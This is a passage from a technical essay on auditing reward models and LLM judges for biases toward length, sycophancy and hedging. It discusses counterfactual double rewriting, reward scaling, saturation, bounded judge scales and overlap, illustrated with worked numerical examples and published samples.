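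This doesn't show that the effect of length is close to zero. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites nine studies, from the first uses of RLHF on language models to 2026, for the claim that rewards are correlated with length independently of the quality of the content. The strength of that evidence depends on how well each study held quality constant. But the paper also gives a reason to expect a real bias. The preferred responses in preference datasets are disproportionately long, so a reward model trained on such data could learn to favor longer responses.

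Results also differ by subject. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) took solutions to mathematics problems that were labelled as preferred, grouped them by length, and averaged the reward in each group. The standard reward models strongly favoured shorter solutions. This comparison is naive, and longer solutions may belong to harder problems, but it does not show the familiar preference for long answers. Three reward models are a narrow basis for general claims about length bias.

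Outside reward modelling, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, generated texts by adjusting features inside a language model and estimated how those features affect an outcome. They too found that naive estimates were significantly biased, because the same text carries both the feature under study and whatever tends to accompany it. They adjusted statistically for the accompanying information and did not test double rewriting.

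Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to a replication, using double rewriting on four other reward models and three language models acting as judges. The models preferred the more verbose version in 60.1% of pairs and the version formatted as a list in 89.5%. Some preference for length therefore remains when both texts are rewrites, but the evidence is weak because only 100 questions tested length. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above an even split. Scoring the same pairs with more models does little to reduce that uncertainty.

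Bharadwaj and colleagues also always started from a plain response, made it more verbose and then rewrote that version to be plain again, so the plain text in each pair has been through one more rewrite than the verbose text. If each rewrite improves the reward, the study underestimates the preference for verbosity, and it has no pairs that start from a verbose response to offset this bias. They did not test the method against a known effect, so their study extends the use of double rewriting more than it validates the method.

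*Compared to What?* (2026) criticizes the wider practice of changing a detail in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and measuring how a language model's output changes. Any such change also alters the wording, and language models respond to wording. The paper proposes counting an effect only if it exceeds what "benign textual modification alone would produce". Double rewriting removes the average effect of rewriting, but an auditor still needs to know how large an estimate can be when nothing important has changed.

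The vowel rewrites offer a rough baseline of this kind. In the ten published samples, changing the first word moved ArmoRM's reward by an average of 0.002, ignoring direction. In the eight published ELI5 samples for length, the average was 0.007, so length matters more to individual answers than the first letter does. The average signed effects are smaller, at 0.002 for length and 0.001 for a vowel, because lengthening raised the reward of some answers and lowered others. The samples are tiny and come from different datasets, but repeating the comparison on the full data would take little work and give a much better idea of whether length has a larger average effect than a trivial edit.

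## What changes when the output is a continuous reward instead of a class?

A two-class sentiment classifier computes an unbounded number, called a logit, and converts it into a probability with σ, the function that the Bradley–Terry model applies to a difference in rewards. A reward model outputs an unbounded number without converting it. This difference matters for an audit because σ is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

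| Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.016 |

A sentiment classifier's probability flattens as it nears 0 or 1, which is known as saturation. Suppose a rewriter is asked to lengthen a glowing review and also adds praise, which raises the logit by 2. If the logit was already 4, an audit based on probabilities is off by only 0.016. If the praise raised a reward model's score by 2 points, the audit would be off by 2 points whatever the original score was.

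Saturation may have made the classifier test of double rewriting too easy. Reber and colleagues describe the outcome as the probability that DistilBERT classifies a review as positive. Film reviews usually take a clear side, so many of these probabilities were likely close to 0 or 1, where off-target changes barely move them. The double-rewrite estimates could then stay near zero even if the errors didn't cancel. The naive estimate could still rise steeply because it compares positive reviews with negative ones, whose probabilities are far apart. Repeating the analysis with logits would require no new rewrites and would be more informative about reward models. The vowel test doesn't have this weakness because FsfairX's scores are unbounded.

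Converting logits to probabilities shrinks true effects as well as errors, but not always in proportion. Suppose a human edit moves a review's logit from 4 to −4, and a language model's rewrite moves it to −6. Measured in logits, the rewrite exaggerates the effect by 25%. Measured in probabilities, the rewrite's effect is −0.980 and the human edit's is −0.964, an error of under 2%. Edits that reverse a classifier's prediction therefore make rewriting look more accurate than it would on a reward.

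A reward is easier to work with in one respect, because its scale doesn't flatten at the extremes as a probability's does. Suppose an attribute adds 1 to a classifier's logit for a text that starts at 0, and the rewriter's polishing adds 4 to both texts in a double-rewrite comparison. The difference in logits is still 1, because the polishing cancels. In probabilities, the true effect is 0.231 but the estimate is 0.011, because both rewrites are in the flat part of the curve. The method's assumption that accidental features simply add to the output can therefore hold for logits and fail for probabilities. It can also fail for a reward, as in the earlier example where formatting changed the effect of length, but the scale doesn't cause that failure.

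An unbounded scale also gives extreme pairs more influence. Suppose an attribute raises the reward by 0.1 in 99 pairs, but in one more pair the rewriter turns the answer into a refusal that scores 10 points lower. The average effect is then −0.001. A probability can't fall by more than 1, so with the same error the average would still be at least 0.089. The proof by Reber and colleagues assumes that rewards are bounded, but the bound can be very large, so an audit with a few hundred pairs may need to report the median as well as the mean.

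### Error measures for a single number

The results of CEBaB's two-class test show what happens to the three distances when the output is effectively one number. The two probabilities add up to 1, so if the positive one rises by d, the negative one falls by d. The cosine distance can then only be 0 (right sign) or 2 (wrong sign), so half its average is the share of wrong signs, except where an effect is exactly zero. Abraham and colleagues report these errors, among others, for BERT.

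| Method | L2 | Cosine | Implied share of wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (Approx) | 0.19 | 0.75 | 38% |
| S-Learner | 0.31 | 0.66 | 33% |
| CONEXP (naive) | 0.51 | 0.64 | 32% |
| Random guess | 0.60 | 0.99 | 50% |

Matching has by far the lowest L2 error but gets the sign wrong more often than the naive method. Saturation could explain this if many edits barely move a confident classifier, because their true effects would then be tiny and could easily have either sign. A wrong sign on a tiny effect adds almost nothing to the L2 error but counts in full towards the cosine distance. The ranking also depends on the number of classes. With five classes, S-Learner had a lower L2 error than matching, and with two it had a higher one, although the two classifiers were also trained differently.

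For a reward model, the L2 distance is the absolute difference between the estimated and true effects, and the norm difference equals it when the two effects have the same sign. Both metrics depend on the reward's units. In the vowel samples, correcting the typos in one review raised FsfairX's score by 2.0, while correcting some of the typos in another raised ArmoRM's score by 0.010. An error of 0.05 would be 2.5% of the first change and five times the second.

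An auditor therefore can't simply average errors across reward models, as Gat and colleagues and *LIBERTy* did across classifiers, because the model with the largest numbers would dominate the result. One solution is to divide each model's average error by the average size of its reference effects. An estimator that always returned zero would then score 1 for every model, so a method would have to score below 1 to be useful. Sign agreement needs no such adjustment, but an auditor should count only pairs whose effect exceeds some minimum size.

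### What one point of reward means

Adding the same amount c(x) to every score for a prompt x doesn't change the Bradley–Terry predictions, and c(x) can differ between prompts. A reward model could give every answer about history 3 points more than every answer about cooking, and its training data would contain no comparison to correct this. If the history answers are also longer, a naive audit would attribute some of those 3 points to length.

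Rewriting avoids this problem because the auditor scores both texts with the same prompt. Matching avoids it only if the matched response answers that prompt too. If the response answers a different prompt, scoring it with its own prompt adds the difference in c(x) to the comparison, and scoring it with the original prompt makes it off topic. Matching did better than rewriting on *LIBERTy*, but the classifiers there read texts without prompts. To use matching in the same way, an auditor of a reward model would need a large pool of real responses to each prompt.

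The Bradley–Terry formula does give the reward a unit. With each extra point, an answer's odds of being preferred grow by a factor of e (about 2.72), so a lead of 0.5 points means a preference probability of about 62%, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. FsfairX scored the two answers about autumn leaves almost equally. The one with the invented hormone led by 0.0156 points, which gives a preference probability of 50.4%. Shinoda and colleagues correct the order by adjusting some of the model's neurons, after which the right answer leads by 0.0625 points, or 51.6%.

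But not every reward model's scores are in these units. ArmoRM scored the list of five hit songs 0.043 higher than the version that named no songs, which would mean that people prefer the list only 51% of the time. That can't be right, so a point on ArmoRM's scale must be worth far more than a point in the formula. An auditor can estimate how much more by collecting human choices between pairs of responses and fitting

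P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β × (R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)))

with a separate β for each reward model. If β were 50 for ArmoRM, the probability for the list would be about 90%.

Ignoring the scale of a reward model's scores can distort its rankings. Shinoda and colleagues use a simple length-bias correction as a baseline for two reward models, subtracting 0.001 points per character. ArmoRM's scores for the published ELI5 samples run from about 0.08 to 0.17. If the same penalty were applied to ArmoRM, an extra 100 characters would lower a score by 0.1 points, more than that entire range, and answers would be ranked almost entirely by how short they are.

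### Comparing two reward models

The Cohen's d that Reber and colleagues report is unaffected by a reward model's scale but depends on which standard deviation the auditor divides by. A standard deviation computed over responses to many prompts includes the variation in c(x), which has no bearing on preferences.

Suppose reward models A and B are both trained and calibrated in Bradley–Terry units, and length raises the score by 0.5 points in A and 0.3 points in B. The scores for any one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 in both models. But A's scores vary much more from prompt to prompt than B's, so the standard deviation over all responses is 4 for A and 1.2 for B.

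| Measure of the length effect | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points of reward | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Preference probability | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Effect divided by the standard deviation over all responses | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Effect divided by the standard deviation within a prompt | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Places that a middling answer gains among 100 others | 19 | 12 |

(The last row assumes that scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution.) Model A has the larger length bias by every measure except the one based on the standard deviation over all responses, which makes model B look twice as biased. This reversal comes entirely from differences between prompts. If the figures for FsfairX and OffsetBias use a standard deviation of this kind, differences between prompts could also explain part of the apparent gap between their length biases. They could affect comparisons between datasets too. The film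 reviews in the vowel test all have the prompt "Write a movie review:", so their scores don't vary by prompt, while the ELI5 answers respond to many different questions.

Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards within each prompt avoids this, but requires several responses per prompt. Some training methods do something similar. For example, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and divides their rewards by their standard deviation.

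A preference probability is easier to interpret than a reward gap, but its value depends on whether the auditor averages before or after converting. Suppose the true gap is 2 points, and rewriting errors make it 4 in half the pairs and 0 in the other half. The average gap is still 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Converting each pair before averaging gives (0.98 + 0.50)/2 = 0.74. The errors cancel only when the average is taken in points, so an auditor who relies on double rewriting should average the rewards before converting them. The result is the probability for an average gap, which may differ from the average probability over all pairs.

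Rank changes suit a reward model whose scores are used only to choose between responses. To build training data, Shinoda and colleagues scored five responses to each prompt and labelled the highest as preferred and the lowest as dispreferred. A gap of 0.016 between the top two has the same effect on these labels as a gap of 10. Ranks stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, so an auditor doesn't need β. But a response's rank depends on the other responses in the comparison, and double rewriting doesn't guarantee a correct average rank change.

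Ties can also make a rank measure uninformative, as happened in one comparison in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which tests language models for demographic bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. The paper reports results in rating points, rank positions or percentage points, and gives the smallest effect that each comparison could reliably detect. It also set in advance the limit for counting a difference as no difference, at 0.090 rating points or 0.067 rank positions. An auditor claiming that length bias is "mainly an artifact" needs a similar limit, in the audit's own unit.

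### Judges that score on a bounded scale

Many evaluations ask a language model to judge answers by giving a score, for example from 1 to 5. These scores are bounded like probabilities, but they also come in steps, which may cover unequal ranges of quality. Suppose a judge gives a 3 to answers with a quality between 0 and 1, a 4 to those between 1 and 4, and a 5 to anything above 4. An attribute that adds 1 to the quality raises the score of an answer at 0.5 from 3 to 4, but an answer at 2 still scores 4. If a rewriter's polishing adds 4 to the quality of every text, both rewrites of either answer score 5, so the double-rewrite estimate is zero.

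Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue that averaging judges' scores as if the steps between them were equal can reverse an effect, and that more data won't fix this. They instead use a many-facet Rasch model, where the probability of each score depends on the system's quality, the prompt's difficulty, the judge's strictness and a separate threshold for each step.

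Katoch and colleagues combine this with a Bradley–Terry model for pairwise choices and fit both to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots. The estimated effect of length is 0.163 per standard deviation, which would turn an even choice into a 54% preference for an answer one standard deviation longer. They describe this as a preference for length regardless of content quality. However, the pairwise model adjusts for each chatbot's overall ability, not the quality of each answer, so the longer answers may also have been better.

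Floors and ceilings in the scores can change an audit's result. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, had two judges score the same replies. Judge A gave the control conversations an average of 0.289, and Judge B gave them 1.207. They ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But in one set of 24 comparisons between treatment and control, Judge A found 22 significant effects and Judge B found only 12, while the number of negative effects rose from one with Judge A to eight with Judge B. The paper attributes this pattern to a floor effect and treats only the order of the chatbots as a firm result. Any audit that subtracts one score from another can have the same problem.

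One remedy is a Tobit model, which treats a score at the limit as "this much or more" (or "this much or less") and estimates the effect on an underlying scale without limits. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applied it to an attitude survey. About 27% of participants gave the highest answer to one question, but the share was nearly the same in both groups and the estimated effect remained 0.02. For another question, the estimate rose only from 0.12 to 0.13. The correction would matter more for a judge that gives most answers a 5, but it would then depend heavily on the assumed shape of the underlying distribution.

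Not every shift near a limit is due to the limit, though. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how earlier scores influence a judge and found that the judge's scores tended to fall. They fell more near the top of the five-point scale, which a ceiling might explain, but scores for answers further down still fell by an average of 0.227 points. An auditor can make the same check by comparing the effect for answers near the limit with the effect for the rest.

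Judges also differ widely in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges marked essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points. If a judge is equally strict with both texts in a pair, its strictness cancels in the difference, as c(x) does. It doesn't cancel if the audit counts scores above a cutoff. One judge in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) averaged only 0.12 points above human workers on a nine-point scale. But its scores clustered near the cutoff of 7, so it accepted 78.4% of cases, while the workers accepted 61.1%.

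A judge distorts a comparison more when its error rates differ between the two sides. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge marks answers as pass or fail, and a change to a system raises its true pass rate by 2 percentage points, to 65%. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by a constant, which the paper's figures imply is 0.85, so the estimate is 1.7 points. If the judge is also 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version, the estimate falls by another 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, to −0.25. A rewriter's direction-dependent changes cause the same kind of error, and a larger sample doesn't remove it here either.

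Even the choice of numbers on the scale can affect the ratings. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten language models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four scales, then converted the ratings to a range of 1 to 7 and compared them with human ratings. Changing only the scale shifted the average error by up to 0.93 points. On the scale from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because a zero in the middle reads as "neutral". Ratings were slightly more accurate on the finer scales, which ran from 0 to 1 with decimals or from 0 to 100.

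A scale can also fail to separate good answers from bad ones. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) gave six judges answers known to be correct. The judges rated them 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, but 97.5% of the time when they could see the answer key. The statistical model that combined the ratings showed no sign of this problem, which only the known answers revealed.

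Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated sentiment more accurately than toxicity. Only 3% of the judge designs had a typical error above half a point for sentiment, compared with 83% for toxicity. The human raters also agreed less about toxicity, with a reliability coefficient of 0.68 against 0.86 for sentiment. Both sets of judge ratings came from the same models and scales, so accuracy on sentiment did not guarantee similar accuracy on an attribute that people find harder to judge.

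## Can length, sycophancy and hedging be changed alone in a long response?

The average treatment effect assumes that a perfect counterfactual could exist, even if no rewriter ever produces one. That assumption is easy to accept for the sentiment of a film review, because someone who loved the film could have hated it, but it is harder to accept for a chatbot's answer.

### Sentiment in an answer to a question

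Reber and colleagues publish an HH-RLHF response that lists potatoes, tomatoes, greens, herbs, eggplant and okra as "popular choices". They told GPT-4o to make the sentiment negative and change nothing else, and it wrote "unpopular choices". An edit like this replaces one opinion with another in a film review, but it can make a true statement false in an answer to a question. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.109 to 0.090 after the edit, and a reward model that ignored tone but penalised false statements could have produced the same fall.

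Rewriting twice doesn't solve this. When asked to make the sentence positive again, GPT-4o wrote that the vegetables "offer unique and exciting options!", which scored 0.107. The double-rewrite estimate of 0.018 therefore compares an enthusiastic recommendation with a claim that is probably false. A round-trip check on the rewards would not detect the problem either, because the original and the second rewrite have nearly the same score.

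Edits that reverse a response's meaning can strongly affect the average. Another response introduces a list of what a bachelor's degree in criminal justice is "able" to do. GPT-4o changed this to "unable", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The average double-rewrite estimate for sentiment over the ten published HH-RLHF samples is 0.020, but it drops to 0.010 without this sample and the earlier one in which bouillabaisse became a disappointing soup. Ten samples are too few to show how common such reversals are.

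Some responses have no sentiment to reverse. When a user asked how to fold clothes uniformly, the response asked whether they wanted the clothes always the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues conclude that sentiment is not well defined for neutral questions. They look for such cases by reading samples, and use only datasets where the attribute is consistently well defined. Their main audit of reward models uses texts from IMDB, ELI5 and HelpSteer but not HH-RLHF, so its sentiment result is about film reviews and is little evidence about the tone of an assistant.

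Film reviews have a milder form of the problem. One reviewer called a film the worst movie and said they rated it 2 instead of 1 only out of kindness. GPT-4o's rewrite called it the best movie but kept the rating of 2. A sentiment classifier can easily label the rewrite positive, but a reward model might give it a lower score for contradicting itself.

### Length

He and colleagues use an example to show that an answer can become longer for many reasons. A user says that a model used to reach 68% accuracy, should reach about 70% after an update, and varies by about 2 percentage points from run to run, then asks what performance to expect. The original answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." He and colleagues rewrote it in six ways, each showing a behaviour that they suspect the public reward model RM-Mistral-7B rewards too much.

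| Behaviour | What the rewrite does | Words |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | Gives the expected accuracy | 6 |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" | 6 |
| Polished prestige style | Changes "can expect" to "may anticipate" and makes the rest more formal | 9 |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats the user's own figures first | 18 |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate | 20 |
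| Scope broadening | Mentions precision and recall as other measures | 23 |
| Verbosity padding | Gives the same answer again in other words | 24 |

Five of the six rewrites are longer than the original, but only the last is meant to be about length. Any words a rewriter adds to lengthen this answer will introduce one of these behaviours or some other. No rewriter can therefore literally follow Reber and colleagues' instruction to make an answer longer "but change *nothing* else".

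An auditor could reasonably give either of these instructions instead:

- "Make this answer longer by repeating or rephrasing what it already says. Add no new information."
- "Make this answer longer by adding relevant detail. Do not repeat anything."

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for each relevant fact, subtracts 0.25 for each repeated sentence, and doesn't respond to the number of words. A rewrite that adds three repeated sentences lowers the reward by 0.75 points, while one that adds three sentences with a new relevant fact in each raises it by 1.5. Both figures are correct, and an auditor could report either as the effect of length.

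Told only to make responses longer, GPT-4o seems to have added explanation in some cases and padding in others. It lengthened a list of the advantages of solid-state drives by explaining them, and ArmoRM's score rose from 0.134 to 0.174. It lengthened an answer by a former user of the website Digg partly by adding that changing platforms had been "quite a journey", and the score fell from 0.113 to 0.110. The average score change over such pairs therefore depends on how often GPT-4o added explanation and how often it added padding.

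Shortening a text again doesn't necessarily remove what was added when it was lengthened. When GPT-4o shortened its long list about solid-state drives, it kept a comparison with hard disks that was not in the original list. The shortened version scored 0.163, so the double-rewrite estimate is 0.010, compared with a single-rewrite estimate of 0.040. Both texts in the double-rewrite comparison include explanations that are not in the original.

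A response is hardest to lengthen without changing anything else when its answer is wrong. In another of He and colleagues' examples, the user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1, and the lower-scoring response gives 4. One proposed explanation for its low score was that it lacked a step-by-step solution. Under the instruction for adding a behaviour, the rewriter may not fix mistakes or add reasoning, so it cannot supply a step-by-step solution. Correct steps would also lead to −1, not 4. The rewriter was allowed to give up in such cases, but it produced a text, and the reward rose by 1.312 points. That rise combines the effects of length, apparent rigour and any change to the arithmetic.

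### Sycophancy

Whether a response is sycophantic depends on the prompt. Reber and colleagues allow for this by defining the attribute W as a function of both the prompt and the response. *BiasReducer*, which edits a reward model to reduce several biases, counts two different behaviours as sycophantic: flattering the user, and agreeing with something the user said that is wrong or unsupported.

Each behaviour suggests its own instruction:

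- "Add a sentence of praise for the user's question. Change nothing else."
- "Rewrite the response so that it agrees with what the user claims. Change nothing else."

One of He and colleagues' prompts is "Why can cattle fly?" A rewriter can easily add praise to an answer that says cattle can't fly. But to make the answer agree with the user, the rewriter would have to explain how cattle fly, which would make it false. So no rewrite can make this answer agree with the user and change nothing else.

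The effect of agreement therefore depends on how often users are right. Suppose a reward model gives every response 2 points, plus 4 more if the response is correct and 1 more if it agrees with the user.

| The user's claim | Reward for agreeing | Reward for disagreeing | Effect of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| False | 3 | 6 | −3 |

If half of the claims are true, the gains and losses in correctness cancel, and the average effect is +1, the amount the reward model adds for agreement. If 80% of the claims are false, the average is −1.4. That average is also correct for its prompts, but an auditor would probably conclude from it that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

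An auditor who counts only agreement with false claims, following *BiasReducer*'s definition, would report −3. That number is right for judging whether training will favour a false answer over a true one. But it does not show the extra point for agreement, which could matter whenever the reward model cannot distinguish the true answer from the false one.

Agreement does have a well-defined counterfactual if the auditor changes the prompt instead of the response. Let y_T be a response that gives the true answer and y_F one that gives the false answer. In prompt x_T the user believes the true answer, and in x_F the user believes the false one. Then

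effect of agreement = ½ × {[R(x_T, y_T) − R(x_T, y_F)] − [R(x_F, y_T) − R(x_F, y_F)]}

In the invented example this is ½ × [(7 − 2) − (6 − 3)] = 1. Both brackets compare the same two responses, so the value of a correct answer cancels between them. Each bracket uses only one prompt, so any constant the reward model adds for that prompt cancels within it. The formula assumes that correctness and agreement add to the reward without interacting. The responses must also read naturally after both versions of the prompt, which rules out an answer that begins by correcting the user.

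Praise is easier to change alone, at least in principle. But "great question" in reply to a question with a false premise may suggest that the premise is true, and a sentence of praise also makes the response longer and warmer.

### Hedging

Hedging is appropriate when the matter is uncertain and misleading otherwise. The user who asked about accuracy had said it varied by about 2 points from run to run, so "around 70%, give or take 2 points" would be a justified hedge and better supported than the original answer. The rewrite by He and colleagues instead adds a confidence of 80–90%, which appears nowhere in the prompt, so its hedge doesn't make the answer better supported.

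The two corresponding instructions could read:

- "Add a word such as 'may' or 'possibly' to every claim that lacks one. Change nothing else."
- "Add a caveat wherever the evidence is uncertain, and nowhere else."

An instruction to hedge every claim would make an answer say that cattle possibly cannot fly, while an instruction to hedge only uncertain claims would leave that answer alone. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a caveat on an open question and subtracts 1 for a caveat on a settled one, and 70% of the questions are settled. Blanket hedging then changes the average score by 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while justified hedging changes it by +0.3. The second instruction is also much harder to follow, because the rewriter must judge how uncertain each claim is. If it misjudges, the audit also measures the effect of its mistakes.

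Adding hedges throughout an answer can also change what it claims. "This drug is safe for children" and "this drug may be safe for children" make different claims, and at most one is good advice. A reward model that measures only accuracy should score them differently.

A single figure for hedging could also hide two strong effects that cancel out. RM-Mistral-7B seemed to overvalue six behaviours, including assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. He and colleagues kept a behaviour only if it came from a response pair that the reward model ranked differently from human raters, and if adding and removing it moved the reward in the expected directions. If both findings are right, this reward model rewards confidence in some answers and numerical caveats in others, and the average effect could be close to zero. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 50 response pairs and single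 rewrites.

A rewriter can also add or remove hedges while changing something else. One of Reber and colleagues' ELI5 answers says that aluminum foil "will definitely keep" things from heating up in the sun. GPT-4o kept the phrase when it lengthened the answer. When it then shortened the longer version, it wrote that foil "can keep" them from heating up and added a reason. The score rose from 0.095 to 0.104. An audit of length would attribute the whole rise to the shorter length.

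*BiasReducer* covers seven attributes and uses controlled rewrites for all of them except hedging. It learns what hedging looks like from differences between existing responses, which it measures by applying a fixed rule to the text. This avoids having to write a counterfactual, but it brings back the confounding that rewrites are supposed to remove.

### Counting an attribute only when it is unwarranted

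To evaluate language models trained with its edited reward models, *BiasReducer* uses Claude Sonnet 5 to check each response for three attributes: sycophancy, unnecessary verbosity and unsupported confidence. An attribute counts only if it is "present and unwarranted by the user's request". Unsupported confidence means asserting something more firmly than the evidence or reasoning in the response allows, for example by removing an appropriate caveat. Excessive hedging isn't one of the three attributes, although under the separate instructions for rating quality, disclaimers must not raise the score by themselves.

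This approach makes the attribute depend on the prompt, as it should for sycophancy and hedging. It also separates length from padding. Before training, responses by the language model Llama-3.2-3B averaged 301 words, and Claude judged 66% of them unnecessarily verbose. After training with an edited version of RM-Mistral-7B, the average length fell by only 3%, to 291 words, while the share judged verbose fell by a sixth, to 55%. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

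In an audit, the ideal result depends on how the attribute is defined. Adding unwarranted length or unwarranted agreement makes a response worse by definition, so a perfect reward model would show a negative effect. An effect of zero would be a fault, because it would mean that the model fails to penalize padding. If the attribute is simply the number of words, the ideal effect may be zero. An effect of −0.2 for "verbosity" could therefore be a good result if verbosity means unwarranted length and a fault if it means word count.

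The definition can also leave very few responses to study. Claude judged only 6% of the responses from each of the two language models to be sycophantic before training. At that rate, an auditor with 100 responses would estimate the average treatment effect on the treated from about six of them. The auditor could still estimate the effect on the untreated by adding sycophancy to the other 94, but only where the user has said something that a response could wrongly agree with, or where flattery would fit.

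### How well do rewriters add and remove behaviours?

Most evidence on the quality of rewrites comes from changing sentiment or facts about a person. On *LIBERTy*'s texts of more than 300 words, rewriting did worse than every form of matching. A study by He and colleagues provides some evidence on a wider range of behaviours, such as answering directly or asking for clarification. They took 50 response pairs and had GPT-5-mini add a proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. Two language models then rated each rewrite from 1 (failed, or changed far too much) to 10 (a minimal edit that did what it should).

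| Type of rewrite | Judge | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Direct | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Evidence-guided | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Evidence-guided | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |
| Random edit | GPT-5-mini | 3.17 | 1.82 |
| Random edit | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.33 | 4.21 |

A direct rewrite, in which the rewriter receives only the behaviour and the response, is closest to what an auditor would normally use. Both judges rated direct removals at least a full point lower than direct additions. One likely reason is that a rewriter can add a behaviour with a single sentence, but removing one requires finding every instance and repairing the surrounding text. Removal should be harder in a long response, where flattery or hedging may appear in every paragraph. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the additions and removals started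 from different responses.

In an evidence-guided rewrite, a language model first marks short phrases that show the behaviour, and the rewriter uses them to guide its edits. This reduced the gap between adding and removing the behaviour to about 0.3 points. Part of the improvement may come from easier cases, since the procedure also keeps only behaviours that are clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response. The method would be hard to apply to length, because no particular phrase makes a response long.

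The ratings are also uncertain, though they are reported to two decimals. GPT-5-mini rated its own rewrites, although GPT-4.1-mini gave similar scores. But for random edits, the two judges differed by 2.39 points on removals and disagreed about which direction was worse. Each score also reflects both whether the behaviour changed and whether the rest of the text stayed the same, so a 7 could mean a clean edit that left some of the behaviour in place or a complete removal that damaged other parts of the text. In an audit, incomplete removal makes the estimated effect too small, while damage to other text can make it too large or too small.

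The examples that He and colleagues call representative contain off-target changes, even when the rewriter was adding a behaviour. One behaviour was asking the user which type of wave they meant. The lower-scoring response to "Why are waves always on land?" ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The rewriter replaced this odd question with the clarifying one, and the reward rose by 2.47 points. To remove the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, the rewriter only had to delete the last sentence, and the reward fell by 0.31. Removing the moon question presumably explains some of the eightfold difference, although the two responses also started from very different scores.

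In the cattle example, the behaviour to be removed was giving a direct answer first. The rewriter moved "cannot fly" to the end of the explanation, but also reworded the explanation, which now begins with what powered flight requires. The fall of 1.31 points includes the effect of both changes. None of these published texts is longer than about 130 words.

In a comparable task, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add one of the suspected behaviours to a rejected response while preserving the content, to build training data for correcting the reward models. They sampled 500 pairs for each behaviour, which would make 3,000 for the six found in RM-Mistral-7B, and 775 of these passed the checks. The checks also excluded texts that were too long and pairs in which the preferred response already had the behaviour, so not all of the losses were rewriting failures. Still, an auditor who plans to discard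 unsatisfactory rewrites may have to discard many, and the remaining responses may not be typical of the original set.

### When an attribute and the content always occur together

The difficulty with length has a statistical counterpart. To separate the effect of an attribute from the effect of content C, an analyst needs responses with and without the attribute for every kind of content:

0 < P(W = 1 | C = c) < 1 for every value c

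Separating the effect of length from the effect of the number of facts requires answers that differ in one but not the other. Statisticians call this condition overlap. Suppose that, in some collection of answers, every extra 20 words contain exactly one extra fact. Answers that are 100 words longer then always have five more facts, and suppose they score 1 point higher. The reward model could be adding 1 point per 100 words, 0.2 points per fact, or some combination of the two.

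| Points per word | Points per fact | Difference for 100 words and 5 facts | Difference for 100 words of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.4 | 1 | −1 |

All three rules fit every answer in the collection equally well, so more answers of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Even the sign of the effect of length is unknown. The effect is not identified, meaning that no method could recover it from these data without further assumptions.

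Lin Gui and Victor Veitch address a related problem in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2023). Veitch later worked on RATE. An analyst who doesn't know which parts of a text are confounders may want to adjust for all of it, but the full text also reveals whether the attribute is present, so the probability above is always 0 or 1 and overlap seems to fail. Gui and Veitch instead adjust for a learned summary that keeps what matters for the outcome and discards what only reveals the attribute. If overlap holds for the summary, the violation is only apparent. But if the content that matters for the outcome always comes with the attribute, as in the table, the violation is real and the summary doesn't remove it.

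Rewriting can help by creating combinations missing from the data. A rewriter could pad an answer by 100 words without adding any facts, and the last column of the table shows that this would distinguish the three rules. Similarly, in the last sample of the classifier test of double rewriting, every long review was positive, so no adjustment for sentiment could have worked, but GPT-4o could write a long negative review or a short positive one.

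Some missing combinations cannot exist, though. No rewriter can produce a correct answer that agrees with a false claim, or shorten an answer that has no repetition while keeping every detail. If asked for such a text, the rewriter must disobey part of the instruction, and the effect the audit measures depends on which part.

Padding doesn't isolate the number of words either, because it adds repetition. If the reward model gives repetition lower scores, the last column combines the effect of 100 words with the effect of repetition. Adding irrelevant sentences instead would mix in the effect of irrelevance.

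### Letting the instruction define the attribute

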